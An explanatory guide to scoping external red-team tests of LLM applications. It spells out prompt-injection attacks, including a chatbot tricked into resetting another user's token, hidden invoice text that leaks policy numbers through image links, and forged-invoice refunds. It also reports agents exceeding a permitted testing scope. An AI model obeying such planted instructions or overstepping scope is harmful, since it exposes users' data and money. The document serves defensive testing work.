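# Scoping External Red-Team Engagements for LLM Applications

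## What an external assessment of an LLM application involves

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that responds to text with text. An LLM application is a product that combines such a model with instructions, data, other software and often the ability to take actions. Examples include a support chatbot, an assistant that searches a law firm's files, and a program that books travel. Organisations that build these products sometimes hire an outside firm to attack the products before real attackers do, and to report the weaknesses it finds. An engagement is one contracted piece of this work, from the first call to the final check on the repairs.

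Scoping takes place before testing and determines what the testers will attack and for how long. According to *LLMs in Applications* (2025), a guide from the security consultancy Include Security, too many hours bring diminishing returns, while too few leave attacks untried or give the client less assurance than it needs.

### The parts of an LLM application

Include Security works through the simple case of a customer-support chatbot that answers questions from public help pages and can also reset a user's account token, a secret string that software uses like a password.

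The model writes the chatbot's replies. It often runs on another company's machines, and the chatbot reaches it through an API, which lets one program call another. The system prompt is text the developers write to set out what the chatbot should do and refuse. Users do not normally see it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) explains that the software joins the system prompt and the user's message before passing them to the model, so the company's rules and the user's words both arrive as text. Retrieval fetches relevant help pages and adds them to that text. Tools are functions the model can call, and this chatbot has one, the token reset. The application also includes user accounts, which establish who is asking and what that person may do, and the surrounding software, which consists of the web page, the account database and the code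 that carries messages between them.

In Include Security's hypothetical attack on this chatbot, a user logged in as Eve asks for a reset of Bob's token. The chatbot refuses, because the system prompt lets users reset only their own. Eve then writes that Bob has requested the reset, and the chatbot resets Bob's token and shows Eve the new one. The design is at fault because the developers left an access decision to the model. In the repaired version, the model can only draft the request, and the account system checks it against Eve's own login, which the model cannot alter. Include Security advises testers to assume that a user can potentially read or do anything the model can.

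A well-tested model therefore does not by itself make an application safe. The Japan AI Safety Institute makes this point about models that run elsewhere. Ajayi's *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, the October 2026 manual of the security firm Hacken, recommends that a scope list the model, the application, retrieval and memory, tools, identity checks, outside services and hosting separately. It also warns against assuming that a safeguard in one layer protects another. The list is longer for an agent, an LLM application that chooses and carries out several steps with tools.

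### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Eve's second message is a small prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's wishes against the developers' instructions. The Japanese guide separates direct injection, which the attacker types in, from indirect injection, which the attacker plants in a web page or document that the model later reads. With indirect injection, the attacker may never open the chatbot, and the victim can be an ordinary user who asked for a summary.

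A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules and produce material it should refuse. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and the two are hard to separate. The Japanese guide's example of direct injection is a user who tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and write a phishing e-mail, which many testers would call a jailbreak. It is probably more useful to distinguish the two by what the attacker gains. The immediate result of a jailbreak is forbidden text, while the injections that worry application owners let the attacker use the application's authority over data, tools and other people's accounts.

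The difference affects what the findings include. Under Ajayi's manual, Hacken reports a jailbreak as a security vulnerability only if it crosses an agreed security boundary or makes a concrete harm possible. A client that mainly fears embarrassing output would want a different rule and should ask for it before work starts.

Eve's two messages involve the top three risks on the 2026 list of LLM application risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time although few recorded incidents involve it, so the ranking reflects expert worry more than recorded losses. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency next. Excessive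 agency means giving a system more power to act than its job requires.

### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

External assessments of LLM applications take their names from two older kinds of security test. A penetration test looks for weaknesses across an agreed surface. The UK government's skill definition, *Penetration testing*, describes it as gaining assurance by trying to breach some or all of a system's security with an adversary's techniques. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's cybersecurity agency, NCSC, compares it to a health check at the doctor's. A red-team exercise pursues an attacker's goal. The glossary entry *red team exercise*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes.

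Penetration testers would test every feature of the support chatbot for injection, data leakage and faulty access control, and report whatever they found. A red team might be told only to take over another customer's account, using any permitted route, perhaps including a phone call to a support employee. It might succeed on the first day and leave most of the application unexamined. The goal also affects what equipment the team needs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this choice to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. The bank would give them lockpicks if it feared burglars, but personnel files if it feared a smooth talker, who would only look suspicious carrying lockpicks.

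Sellers of AI testing do not keep to this distinction between pentesting and red teaming. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* covers prompt injection, data leakage and abuse of agents, while the company's separate "AI Red Teaming" product tests for bias, harmful output and breaches of guidelines. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* uses "pentesting" for conventional security testing and "AI red teaming" for attacks specific to AI, so prompt injection counts as red teaming. The Cloud Security Alliance uses the two names for the same thing. The testing firm usd reviews a buyer's guide in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) and remarks that what the guide calls red teaming is what German-speaking clients know as a pentest.

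Practitioners also use "red team" to mean different things. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of outsourced red-team firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, whereas a risk manager described testing an AI in advance to keep it from producing harmful content. A client therefore learns very little from seeing the term on a quote. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test a working system or only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. Clients can define the work more clearly by asking which components the testers will attack and what result would count as a success than by asking for a "red team".

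### The parties and the stages

The client is the organisation whose application the testers attack. The provider is the outside firm or team that does the testing. The third party is the model supplier, the company whose model the application calls, and it often takes no part in the contract. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that application developers often run their own tests even when the model's developer has already tested it, and says this is especially important when the model's developer keeps its full results private. One company can be both client and supplier, as OpenAI is when it brings in outsiders to test its own models, a practice described in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

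An engagement usually runs in something like this order:

1. On the first call the client explains what the application does and what it fears. Clients quite often do not know what they need tested, according to PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of an older standard for penetration testers, so the provider has to act as a guide.
2. A questionnaire follows. HackerOne's asks about the number of AI functions and agents, the use of retrieval, differences between user roles, the model, its filters and its rate limits, and the company works out testing hours from the answers.
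3. In the architecture review the provider studies system diagrams and follows the text into and out of the model, to learn whether someone who controls the model's output could reach the rest of the system.
4. The provider estimates the effort, normally in person-days (one tester working for one day).
5. Both sides decide whether to proceed, narrow the work, defer it or decline.
6. They sign a contract: a statement of work for the scope and price, and rules of engagement for what testers may do.
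7. Testing begins, preferably in a staging environment, a copy of the application where attacks cannot hurt real users. Ajayi tells testers to verify that an unauthorised action really happened, since a model may announce a reset it never performed.
8. The provider delivers a report with evidence, severity ratings and steps to reproduce each finding.
9. The client makes the fixes. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip this step in their eagerness to launch.
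10. At the retest the provider checks the repairs. Hacken marks a finding as resolved only after trying the original attack and variations on it.

In practice, the order varies, sometimes in ways that matter. The British provider Claranet (2024) requires a completed scoping document before it quotes a price. The Japanese guide's fifteen steps begin with management's decision to test, before the budget and the choice of provider. According to PTES, the detailed scoping meeting often takes place after the contract is signed. In that case, the client and provider have committed themselves before either knows whether the application suits the test.

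### The fit criteria

A fit criterion is a condition for judging, before anyone signs a contract, whether an engagement is likely to produce findings the client can use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of such testing, so the four criteria below are working categories, not an industry standard.

- Complexity: an application that only repeats public help pages may absorb the whole budget and yield nothing the client could not have found alone.
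- Access: testers without suitable accounts, or without records of what the application did, can spend their days guessing and still miss the serious faults.
- Stakeholder readiness: if no system owner (the person with authority to change the application and accept its remaining risk) takes part, nobody acts on the report.
- Time and budget: too few person-days can produce a clean report that reflects how little the testers tried.

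Readiness is the easiest to overlook because it concerns the client's organisation rather than its software. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends better communication between testers and system owners so that findings lead to repairs.

### Older habits and random output

Much of the procedure comes from network and website testing. PTES recommends questionnaires that count internet addresses, login systems and web pages. It also recommends a 20% margin on the time estimate, a firm end date, a time limit for retests and separate permission from any third party that hosts part of the system. The dates and permissions carry over well, but the counts do not, since an LLM application that shows the user a single text box may have a payroll database behind it. Include Security instead bases the hours on what the model can access. PTES notes a similar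 problem in older tests, where a firm that charges $100,000 to test a hundred addresses cannot properly test one business-critical application for $1,000. In the *AI pentest scoping playbook*, the security blogger devansh complains that AI builders still scope these tests as if they were testing a simple web application from 2015.

Random output makes LLM applications harder to test. A missing access check in ordinary software generally fails the same way every time, but a model can give different answers to the same message. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an attack that fails during the test may succeed later against the live application. It advises testers to define success and set the number of repetitions in advance. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also accounts for this variation by counting a test case as broken if at least one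 of N separate attempts succeeds.

The number of attempts testers make can greatly change an assessment's findings. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections hidden in web content, used 1,024 tasks to test agents built on seven different models. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the attack as they went, success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. The original injections had succeeded about four times as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5, but the repeated attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.5. A provider with time for only one pass would have judged all seven nearly safe. The increase came from revising the attacks as well as repeating them, so the figures do not measure chance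 alone.

Retests have the same problem. Suppose an attack works on 10% of tries and each try is independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is 0.9ⁿ. A tester who replays it five times after a supposed fix has a 59% chance of seeing five failures even if the fix did nothing. It takes 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%. An older contract that allows half a day to "confirm the fixes" may not leave enough time for that many tries.

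The supplier may also change the model between test and retest. 7ASecurity's *LLM Pentesting Checklist* (2026) tells clients to establish which model versions are in scope, because a model behind someone else's API can behave differently between releases. Ajayi limits every result to the recorded versions and dates. If an attack no longer works at the retest, the cause may be the client's repair or the supplier's update, and telling which requires a record of the model version on both dates.

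## Deciding whether an outside test would answer the client's question

An outside test is worth paying for if a plausible result would change what the client does. On the first call, a provider can ask why the client wants a test, and then what the client would do if it went badly.

### Reasons for buying a test

Some clients want to find flaws before release. If testers prove that the support chatbot lets one customer reset another's account token, the client should delay the launch or launch without the reset tool. A collection of rude replies probably would not change the launch plan. If the launch will go ahead whatever the testers find, the test can still give developers a list of flaws to fix, but the client should not call it a release check.

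A client that wants to check a fix only needs to know whether the old attack or a close variation still works. If either works even once, the fix failed and the feature should stay off. The original report contains most of what a tester needs, so the client's own staff can often run this test without a new engagement.

Before buying a test that a customer has asked for, the client should find out what kind of test the customer will accept, how recent it must be, who must run it, and, most importantly, whether an open finding would block the sale. If no finding would block the sale, the customer only wants a document, and a modest test may be enough.

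Legal duties need more care, because sellers mention them loosely. *How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach*, Bozdemir's guide for HackerOne, recommends a standalone test plus red teaming for systems that need audit-ready evidence, and gives the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as examples. The Act is law, but the framework is voluntary. The Act also sets different duties, with different start dates, for companies that supply models and companies that build on them. A client buying for legal reasons should ask its lawyer which article applies, when it starts to bind this product, and whether it requires an outside tester or accepts the client's own records. If the lawyer cannot name an article, the client should judge the purchase on its other merits.

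The remaining common reason for commissioning a test is an internal dispute about risk. Suppose the product manager believes that the account system blocks every unauthorised reset, and the security lead does not. One working attack would settle the dispute, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence, so the two should agree beforehand how much unsuccessful effort would satisfy the security lead. Sometimes a developer can settle the question in an afternoon by reading the code. If both sides agree on what an attacker could do but disagree on whether the company should tolerate it, a test will not resolve the dispute.

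### Why "can it be broken?" is a weak question

If the client wants to know whether its application can be broken, the answer is almost certainly yes, and the client doesn't need to pay for a test to learn that. The best public evidence comes from contests run by Gray Swan, a company that offers prizes for attacking AI systems.

Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, describe the contest of March and April 2025. Contestants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, each with mock tools and a written policy. They tried to make the agent break the policy, for example by disclosing another patient's records. Automated judges scored the entries, and government experts heard appeals. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%, with repeated successes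 against all 22 models. The success rate per session was 5.7% for direct injection and 27.1% for indirect injection.

The researchers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one try per target behaviour, the models broke policy on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. Within 10 to 100 tries, most models broke policy on nearly all of them. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

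A successor contest focused on indirect injection and made success harder by also requiring that the attack leave no sign in the agent's final reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes were still rising roughly in line with attempts when the contest ended. The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for injections against production agents.

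These numbers do not transfer directly to a client's product. Contestants in the 2026 study could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Most real attackers know less, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The tools were also simulated, and a real account system might have rejected the model's call. The contests therefore give good reason to expect that somebody can make the model misbehave, but they are much weaker evidence of what an attacker would gain.

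A better question names the attacker, the starting access and the harm. For the chatbot, the client could ask whether a customer with an ordinary account can obtain another customer's token, and whether the client's logs would record it. In SecurityWeek's *Red Teaming AI*, security chief Matt Honea describes red teaming as a way to learn what happens when things break. CSET warns that a test can leave the client with a false sense of security if the testers' tools do not match the client's real priorities.

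An example with invented figures shows how much the quality of the test matters. Suppose the client thinks there is a 30% chance that customers can take over other accounts through the reset tool. Such a flaw would cost $200,000, and launching without the tool would cost $30,000 in extra support work. Launching the tool untested has an expected loss of 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000, so the client should leave it out and accept the $30,000 cost.

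Now add a test that finds the flaw, if it exists, with probability *d*. The client drops the tool after a finding and launches it after a clean report. Its expected cost is

0.3*d* × $30,000 + 0.3(1 − *d*) × $200,000 = $60,000 − $51,000*d*.

A perfect test brings the cost down to $9,000 and is therefore worth up to $21,000. A test that would catch the flaw 70% of the time brings it to $24,300 and is worth only $5,700. If *d* is below about 0.59, the cost exceeds $30,000, which means that even a clean report should not persuade the client to launch the tool. The test then has no value for this decision, however professional the report looks. (The sum leaves out repairs. A flaw that developers can fix cheaply before launch makes finding it worth more.)

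Nobody knows *d* precisely for a real engagement, but a client can at least ask the provider what conclusions a clean report would justify. If the provider cannot answer, the test on offer will probably only show whether the application can be broken.

### Comparing the ways to test

An external red team is one of several options, and the cheaper ones often answer the question.

| Way of testing | Finds well | Tends to miss | Client's staff time |
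|---|---|---|---|
| Own testing with open tools | Known types of attack; old flaws that return after a change | Whatever the developers did not think of | Writing cases, reading results, rerunning after each change |
| Testing run by AI agents | Familiar flaws in quantity; injections that need many revisions | Breaches of rules peculiar to the business | Setting up, supervising, discarding false reports |
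| Conventional penetration test | Faulty access checks; weaknesses in the website, API and hosting | Injection, retrieval leaks and tool misuse, unless the scope includes them | Supplying accounts, answering questions |
| External red team | Whether an attacker can reach a named goal by combining weaknesses | Flaws that lie off the route to the goal | Agreeing goals and limits, staying on call |
| Bug bounty | Odd flaws that suit one researcher's particular skills | Areas that pay badly or that outsiders cannot reach | Reading every report, valid or not, for as long as it runs |

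The client's own testing is the natural place to start, because otherwise the client will pay outsiders to find what a free tool would have shown it. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page for developers, recommends Promptfoo, an open-source framework that generates attack cases and records how the application responds. OpenAI also sells a managed service to large customers, who may submit only what they own or have express permission to test. Staff can repeat in-house tests at every release, which no outside firm will do cheaply. The weakness of in-house testing is that the people who wrote the system prompt usually also decide what to attack.

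A conventional penetration test suits a client whose actual concern is the website around the model. KirkpatrickPrice's *AI Security Testing*, a vendor page, lists prompt injection, retrieval leakage, tool misuse and excessive agency among the risks that a traditional web test may not fully cover. The two kinds of testing complement each other, and OWASP AI Exchange counts conventional testing as one of three strategies for an AI system, alongside attacks on the model and checks that it still performs as specified. Bozdemir suggests adding a few AI checks to an ordinary penetration test when the product is a simple chatbot on a commercial model, with no tools or long-term memory. For agents that take real actions, the same guide recommends red teaming combined with a bug bounty. HackerOne sells all of these services, so the recommendations for more extensive testing deserve some suspicion,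 but the advice for simple chatbots would save a small client money.

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for each valid flaw they report, but the client also has to read the invalid reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts how cURL, a widely used networking tool, ended its bounty in early 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports. The share of valid submissions had dropped from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, so maintainers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading twenty. An open-source project is an easy target for such reports, and a bounty restricted to invited researchers might fare better, but a client with nobody to sort reports should not open a bounty.

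### What outsiders add

External testers did not design the application and get no bonus for launching it, so they are more independent than the client's own staff. That independence is limited because the client pays them, chooses the scope and may hire them again. It is most useful when the report's reader would distrust the client's own account, as a customer or one side of an internal dispute might.

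Outside testers also bring different attack ideas. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to test the same university network of about 8,000 machines and asked each to spend at least ten hours on it. Individuals found between 3 and 13 flaws, and together they found 49 distinct ones. Most testers found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. A network that size has far more places to look than a chatbot, so findings would probably overlap more on a small application. Even so, the result favours using a second tester and not treating one tester's clean report as conclusive.

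A stock set of jailbreak prompts adds almost none of this. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) replayed the human attacks from a late-2025 round of the Gray Swan contest against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and all of them failed. An automated attacker that wrote new attacks for the same scenarios still succeeded in a small share of attempts, under 4%. A provider who ran only the old set would have reported a perfect score. In Zou and colleagues' 2025 data, by contrast, recycled attacks broke most models within a few tries. Suppliers now train their models against known attacks, after which a published prompt loses much of its value as a test.

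OWASP published its criteria for choosing a vendor on February 4, 2026, partly to help buyers tell serious testing from what its summary calls "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security gives the warning signs:

- stock jailbreak libraries that the vendor passes off as original work
- promises of one-click testing or complete coverage
- tests that look only at the model's text and ignore tool calls and other actions
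- severity scores that the vendor cannot explain or reproduce

Good vendors, according to the same account, run reproducible multi-turn attacks and report findings specific to the client's system. They have a person verify each serious finding and explain what it would mean for the business. They can also say how long they keep the client's data and whether a third-party model supplier receives it. A buyer can check much of this by asking for a redacted report from an earlier job. If every finding in it would apply to any chatbot, the vendor probably ran a library of prewritten attacks.

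usd objects that the criteria rely heavily on automated tools and leave out the web pages, APIs and permission systems around the model. It also finds the split between simple and advanced systems too coarse. usd sells expert testing, so it has an interest in criticizing the reliance on automated tools. Its objection about the surrounding system is harder to dismiss, because the fix for Eve's attack on the support chatbot was in the account system.

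### How far AI-run testing replaces people

AI has removed much of the reason to pay people to look for familiar flaws in ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, finds that by October 2025 agents could discover, confirm and patch real flaws without human help, and that they have since reached expert-level correctness in discovering and confirming them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites Mozilla, which made 423 security fixes to the Firefox browser in April 2026 while using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025.

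The same has happened with prompt injection. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the automated attacker that Wallace and colleagues describe, reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of recreated contest scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. GPT-Red sends a draft attack to the target, reads what the target does and revises the attack. OpenAI keeps the model for internal use, but clients can get some of the benefit from the general-purpose GPT-5.5, which roughly matched the human average with a single attack and did much better when it could try drafts on the target.

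The 13% figure probably understates what a good professional can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests mix experts with novices, and that an automated attacker can make orders of magnitude more attempts, so averages are a poor basis for comparison. The contest also fixed in advance where the attack would go and what it should achieve. In a client engagement, testers spend a good share of their days working out where an attacker could get in and what would be worth stealing. Wallace and colleagues concede that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

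OpenAI tried GPT-Red on one live product, an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red made the agent cut a price to 50 cents, order a new item to sell at a loss and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red started with those three goals, a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. A client that can supply the same things should expect an AI attacker to do well against its own agent.

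Agents are weakest on business-logic flaws, where the software works as built but breaks a rule specific to the business. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) tested six agents on 132 real examples, disguising the software so that they could not recall published reports. In one example, which closely resembles Eve's attack, an ordinary user could create an access token in an administrator's name. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, found the target flaw in 23% of attempts, and all six agents missed 69 of the 132 flaws. Access to source code raised the average success rate from 11% to 18%. On a subset of 20 flaws, restoring the software's name raised the success rate from 21% to 41%. A client's private application has no published reports to recall, so the lower figure is the better guide.

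There are reasons to treat that 23% with caution. Each attempt had only 20 minutes and $5. A longer run with $50 per attempt solved three of ten previously unsolved flaws. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so the study has no result for it. No human testers faced the same tasks, so we don't know how much better a person would have done in 20 minutes. The reasons for failure are more useful to a client than the score. In about 35% of failed attempts, the agent never worked out who should be allowed to do what. A client can write those rules down and give them to the tester, whether human or AI.

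People who sell human testing describe the market in similar terms. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague says that routine findings will earn less and that people keep an edge on flaws such as an abusable refund process, though she would not say how long that edge will last. In her company's survey, 72% of researchers called business-logic flaws their fastest-growing category. Buyers seem warier of AI testing. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a survey in which over three-quarters of security professionals said that AI scanners had missed critical flaws. The survey measures trust and is little evidence of whether people would have caught the same flaws.

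AI-run testing also needs human supervision. In Lin and colleagues' trial, the best agent beat nine of the ten professionals and cost less per hour, but 18% of its reports were wrong, and a researcher watched it throughout and could stop it. Newer models still need watching. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in a July 2026 evaluation in which agents went beyond the permitted scope, although the instructions named the off-limits systems. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. The institute had given the agents live internet access and switched off some safeguards, as a client might do to get a realistic test.

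For most clients, it makes sense to run the open tools and an AI agent against a copy of the application first, and to give the results to any outside firm they hire. The firm can then spend its time testing the business rules and the entry points that nobody gave the agent, and checking whether the agent's findings are real. If a provider's proposal mostly repeats work the agent has already done, the client should ask for a smaller engagement.

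## Judging whether the system is complex enough, and settled enough, to test

Before estimating hours, the provider needs to know what components are behind the application's text box and whether they will still be in use when the report arrives.

A hypothetical insurer has two products, a claims assistant and an information bot. The claims assistant serves policyholders who have logged in. A customer describes a loss and uploads photographs, a repair invoice or a doctor's letter. The assistant reads the documents, retrieves the customer's policy record and can issue refunds of up to $500 without approval. It sends larger claims, with a written summary, to a claims handler on the insurer's staff, and a separate agent uses the same summary to score the claim for fraud. The assistant also keeps notes so customers can return to a claim days later. The information bot is on the insurer's public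 website. It uses the public help pages to answer questions, needs no login and has no tools.

### Taking the inventory

An inventory lists what can enter an application, what the application can reach and where its output goes. OWASP's project page *AI Red Teaming* advises organisations to start with an inventory and to rate each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. The client's developers can write the first draft, but the provider should then compare it with the actual configuration, because people tend to list what they meant to build.

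1. Entry points: list every way that text, images or files get to the model, and who controls each one. Uploaded files and incoming e-mail are easier to forget than the chat box.
2. Readable data: list what the model can retrieve, and who can add to it. devansh asks who controls the loading of documents, since anyone who can add a document can put instructions in it.
3. Tools: for each one, record what it changes, whose permissions it uses and what limits the surrounding software enforces. A tool that runs code deserves its own line.
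4. User roles: record who must not see or do what, including one customer with respect to another.
5. Memory: find out whether text from one session can affect a later one. SRLabs' *AI Security*, a security firm's service page, describes tests for planted entries that lie dormant until something triggers them.
6. Other agents: list the agents that read this one's output, with their permissions. Help Net Security mentions attacks in which an ordinary user's agent ends up calling an administrator's tools.
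7. Output: follow the model's text to every browser, staff screen, database and program that receives it.

The scope of a test also depends on who hosts and trains the model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a client that calls an established supplier's API leaves the supplier to secure the model's servers, but must still protect its own API keys and control how the application displays replies. A client that hosts a model must also secure access to it, and one that trains or fine-tunes a model should have testers examine the training data and what the model might leak from it.

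The insurer's two products come out like this:

| | Claims assistant | Information bot |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Chat; uploaded documents, some written by garages or doctors | Chat |
| Readable data | Policy records, earlier claims | Public help pages |
| Tools | Refunds up to $500 | None |
| User roles | Policyholder, claims handler, administrator | Anonymous visitor |
| Memory | Notes on each claim | Current conversation only |
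| Other agents | Fraud-scoring agent | None |
| Output | Customer's browser, handler's screen, fraud agent, payment system | Visitor's browser |

The entries for data and tools should cover everything the application's credentials can access. SRLabs gives the example of an invented support assistant that needs to read the ticket a user has opened and search public help articles. Its service account can also read every ticket in the organisation and the internal wiki, call the user-administration API, and use a directory token that works outside the application. No feature needs these extra permissions, so a description of features would omit them. The claims assistant needs one customer's policy at a time, but if its account can open every policy, the inventory should list them all.

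### The reachability rule

Include Security's rule that a user can reach whatever the model can reach also helps to estimate testing hours from an inventory. A user can send text to the model, and the model can call the account system, so the user can probably reach the account system, as Eve did.

In the token-reset example, the help documents add very little to the attack surface because anyone can already read them. The account system adds nearly all of it, through a single function. Include Security would therefore reduce the hours for a feature with minimal access and increase them for one with wider access. It offers no formula, and the rule is better for ranking parts of an application than for estimating how many days to test.

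The rule is also a starting assumption, and it may not hold if a control outside the model restricts what a tool can do. Suppose the insurer's payment service takes the customer's identity from the login session, and checks the claim and the $500 limit itself. A manipulated assistant could then obtain only refunds that the customer could have obtained anyway. Testers would still need to test those checks, but they could spend less time trying to manipulate the model. For every tool in the inventory, the provider should ask what software outside the model decides whether to allow a call. If the developers answer by quoting the system prompt, that tool needs more testing hours.

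Sometimes removing the access is cheaper than testing it. In Include Security's preferred design, the support chatbot explains how users can reset their own tokens and has no connection to the reset function. A client that accepts this design during scoping removes the most serious thing to test before paying for a test.

Internal products need the same treatment. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of assessments by the company's red team. The most common failure was a lack of access control on the agent itself. Several agents held individual users' credentials and would respond to any authorised user on the internal network. NVIDIA gives no counts, so the finding is weak evidence of how common this is elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to treat a "staff only" entry in the inventory as sufficient.

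A model's output can also give an attacker access to whatever displays or executes it, a route that an inventory covering only the model's tools would miss. If a web page displays the model's reply without first neutralising any code in it, an attacker may be able to run a script in the reader's browser, which is called cross-site scripting (XSS). OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in an incident database, records a case in Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. Researchers combined prompt injection with XSS, which allowed the theft of session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, and might have opened corporate systems. Lenovo fixed the flaw. In a client engagement, testers at the security firm Quarkslab gained administrator access by combining ordinary web bugs with the way a chatbot handled formatting and images in its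 replies.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick test for the danger of data theft. Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", asks whether an agent combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

If it has all three, an attacker can plant instructions that make the agent fetch the data and send it away. The data can leave through a request to another website, a link the user clicks, or an image the browser loads, even if the agent has no obvious communication tool.

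The claims assistant has private data and reads outsiders' documents. A dishonest garage could hide instructions in white text on a repair invoice, which a customer then uploads. The assistant, with the policy record already in its input, would read the hidden text and follow the instruction to add an image to its reply, with the customer's policy number in the image's web address. The customer's browser would try to load the image, and the garage's server would record the address. The attack fails if the chat window refuses images from unknown sites, so whether the assistant meets Willison's test depends on a display setting that a product manager may not know about.

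Now suppose the customer is dishonest and uploads a forged invoice with an instruction to treat the damage as verified and pay $500. This attack works without sending any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers it because the rule widens "a way to send data out" to include changing the state of a system. Under the rule, an agent may combine at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval.

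The claims assistant has all three properties and pays small refunds unsupervised, so it is a strong candidate for an external test. The information bot processes untrustworthy input, since anyone can type into it, but it has neither of the other two properties.

The insurer can also use Meta's rule to change the design before buying the test, for example by requiring a handler to approve every refund. However, Meta warns that people may confirm blindly, and a handler who sees two hundred small refunds a day probably will. If the insurer adds this step, testers should examine the approval screen. An attacker who controls the model's summary of the claim can mislead a handler who sees only that summary. The handler can check the summary if the screen also shows the amount, the payee and the original invoice from the insurer's records.

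An application that does well on Willison's and Meta's tests may still need an ordinary penetration test. Meta lists excessive privileges and an agent's own mistakes among the problems its rule does not solve. SRLabs describes a publicly reachable company assistant with a developers' debugging mode left on. From there, SRLabs obtained administrator credentials and then the identity tokens the assistant held, without touching the model. SRLabs stresses that this is one case and does not show how common such problems are.

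### How much autonomy matters

Clients often describe a product as "agentic" and expect the word to determine the size of the test. Published scales of autonomy are more precise. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* has four levels, based on who or what decides the order of steps. The insurance examples here were added for this report.

| Level | How the application runs | Insurance example | What testers can trace |
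|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request causes one call to one model | A button that rewrites a letter | One call |
| 1 | Several calls in a fixed order | A bot that always searches the help pages, then answers | The single path |
| 2 | The model chooses at fixed points | An assistant that sends claims down a motor, home or travel route | Every path, from a list |
| 3 | The model chooses its steps freely and can revise its plan | The claims assistant | A sample of paths |

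The jump from level 2 to level 3 matters most for a scope. A level 2 application has no loops, so a tester can list every route that untrusted text could take to a sensitive tool. At level 3, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the claims assistant can choose among four actions at each step and takes ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. Testers won't try them all, so a clean report covers only the sequences they tried.

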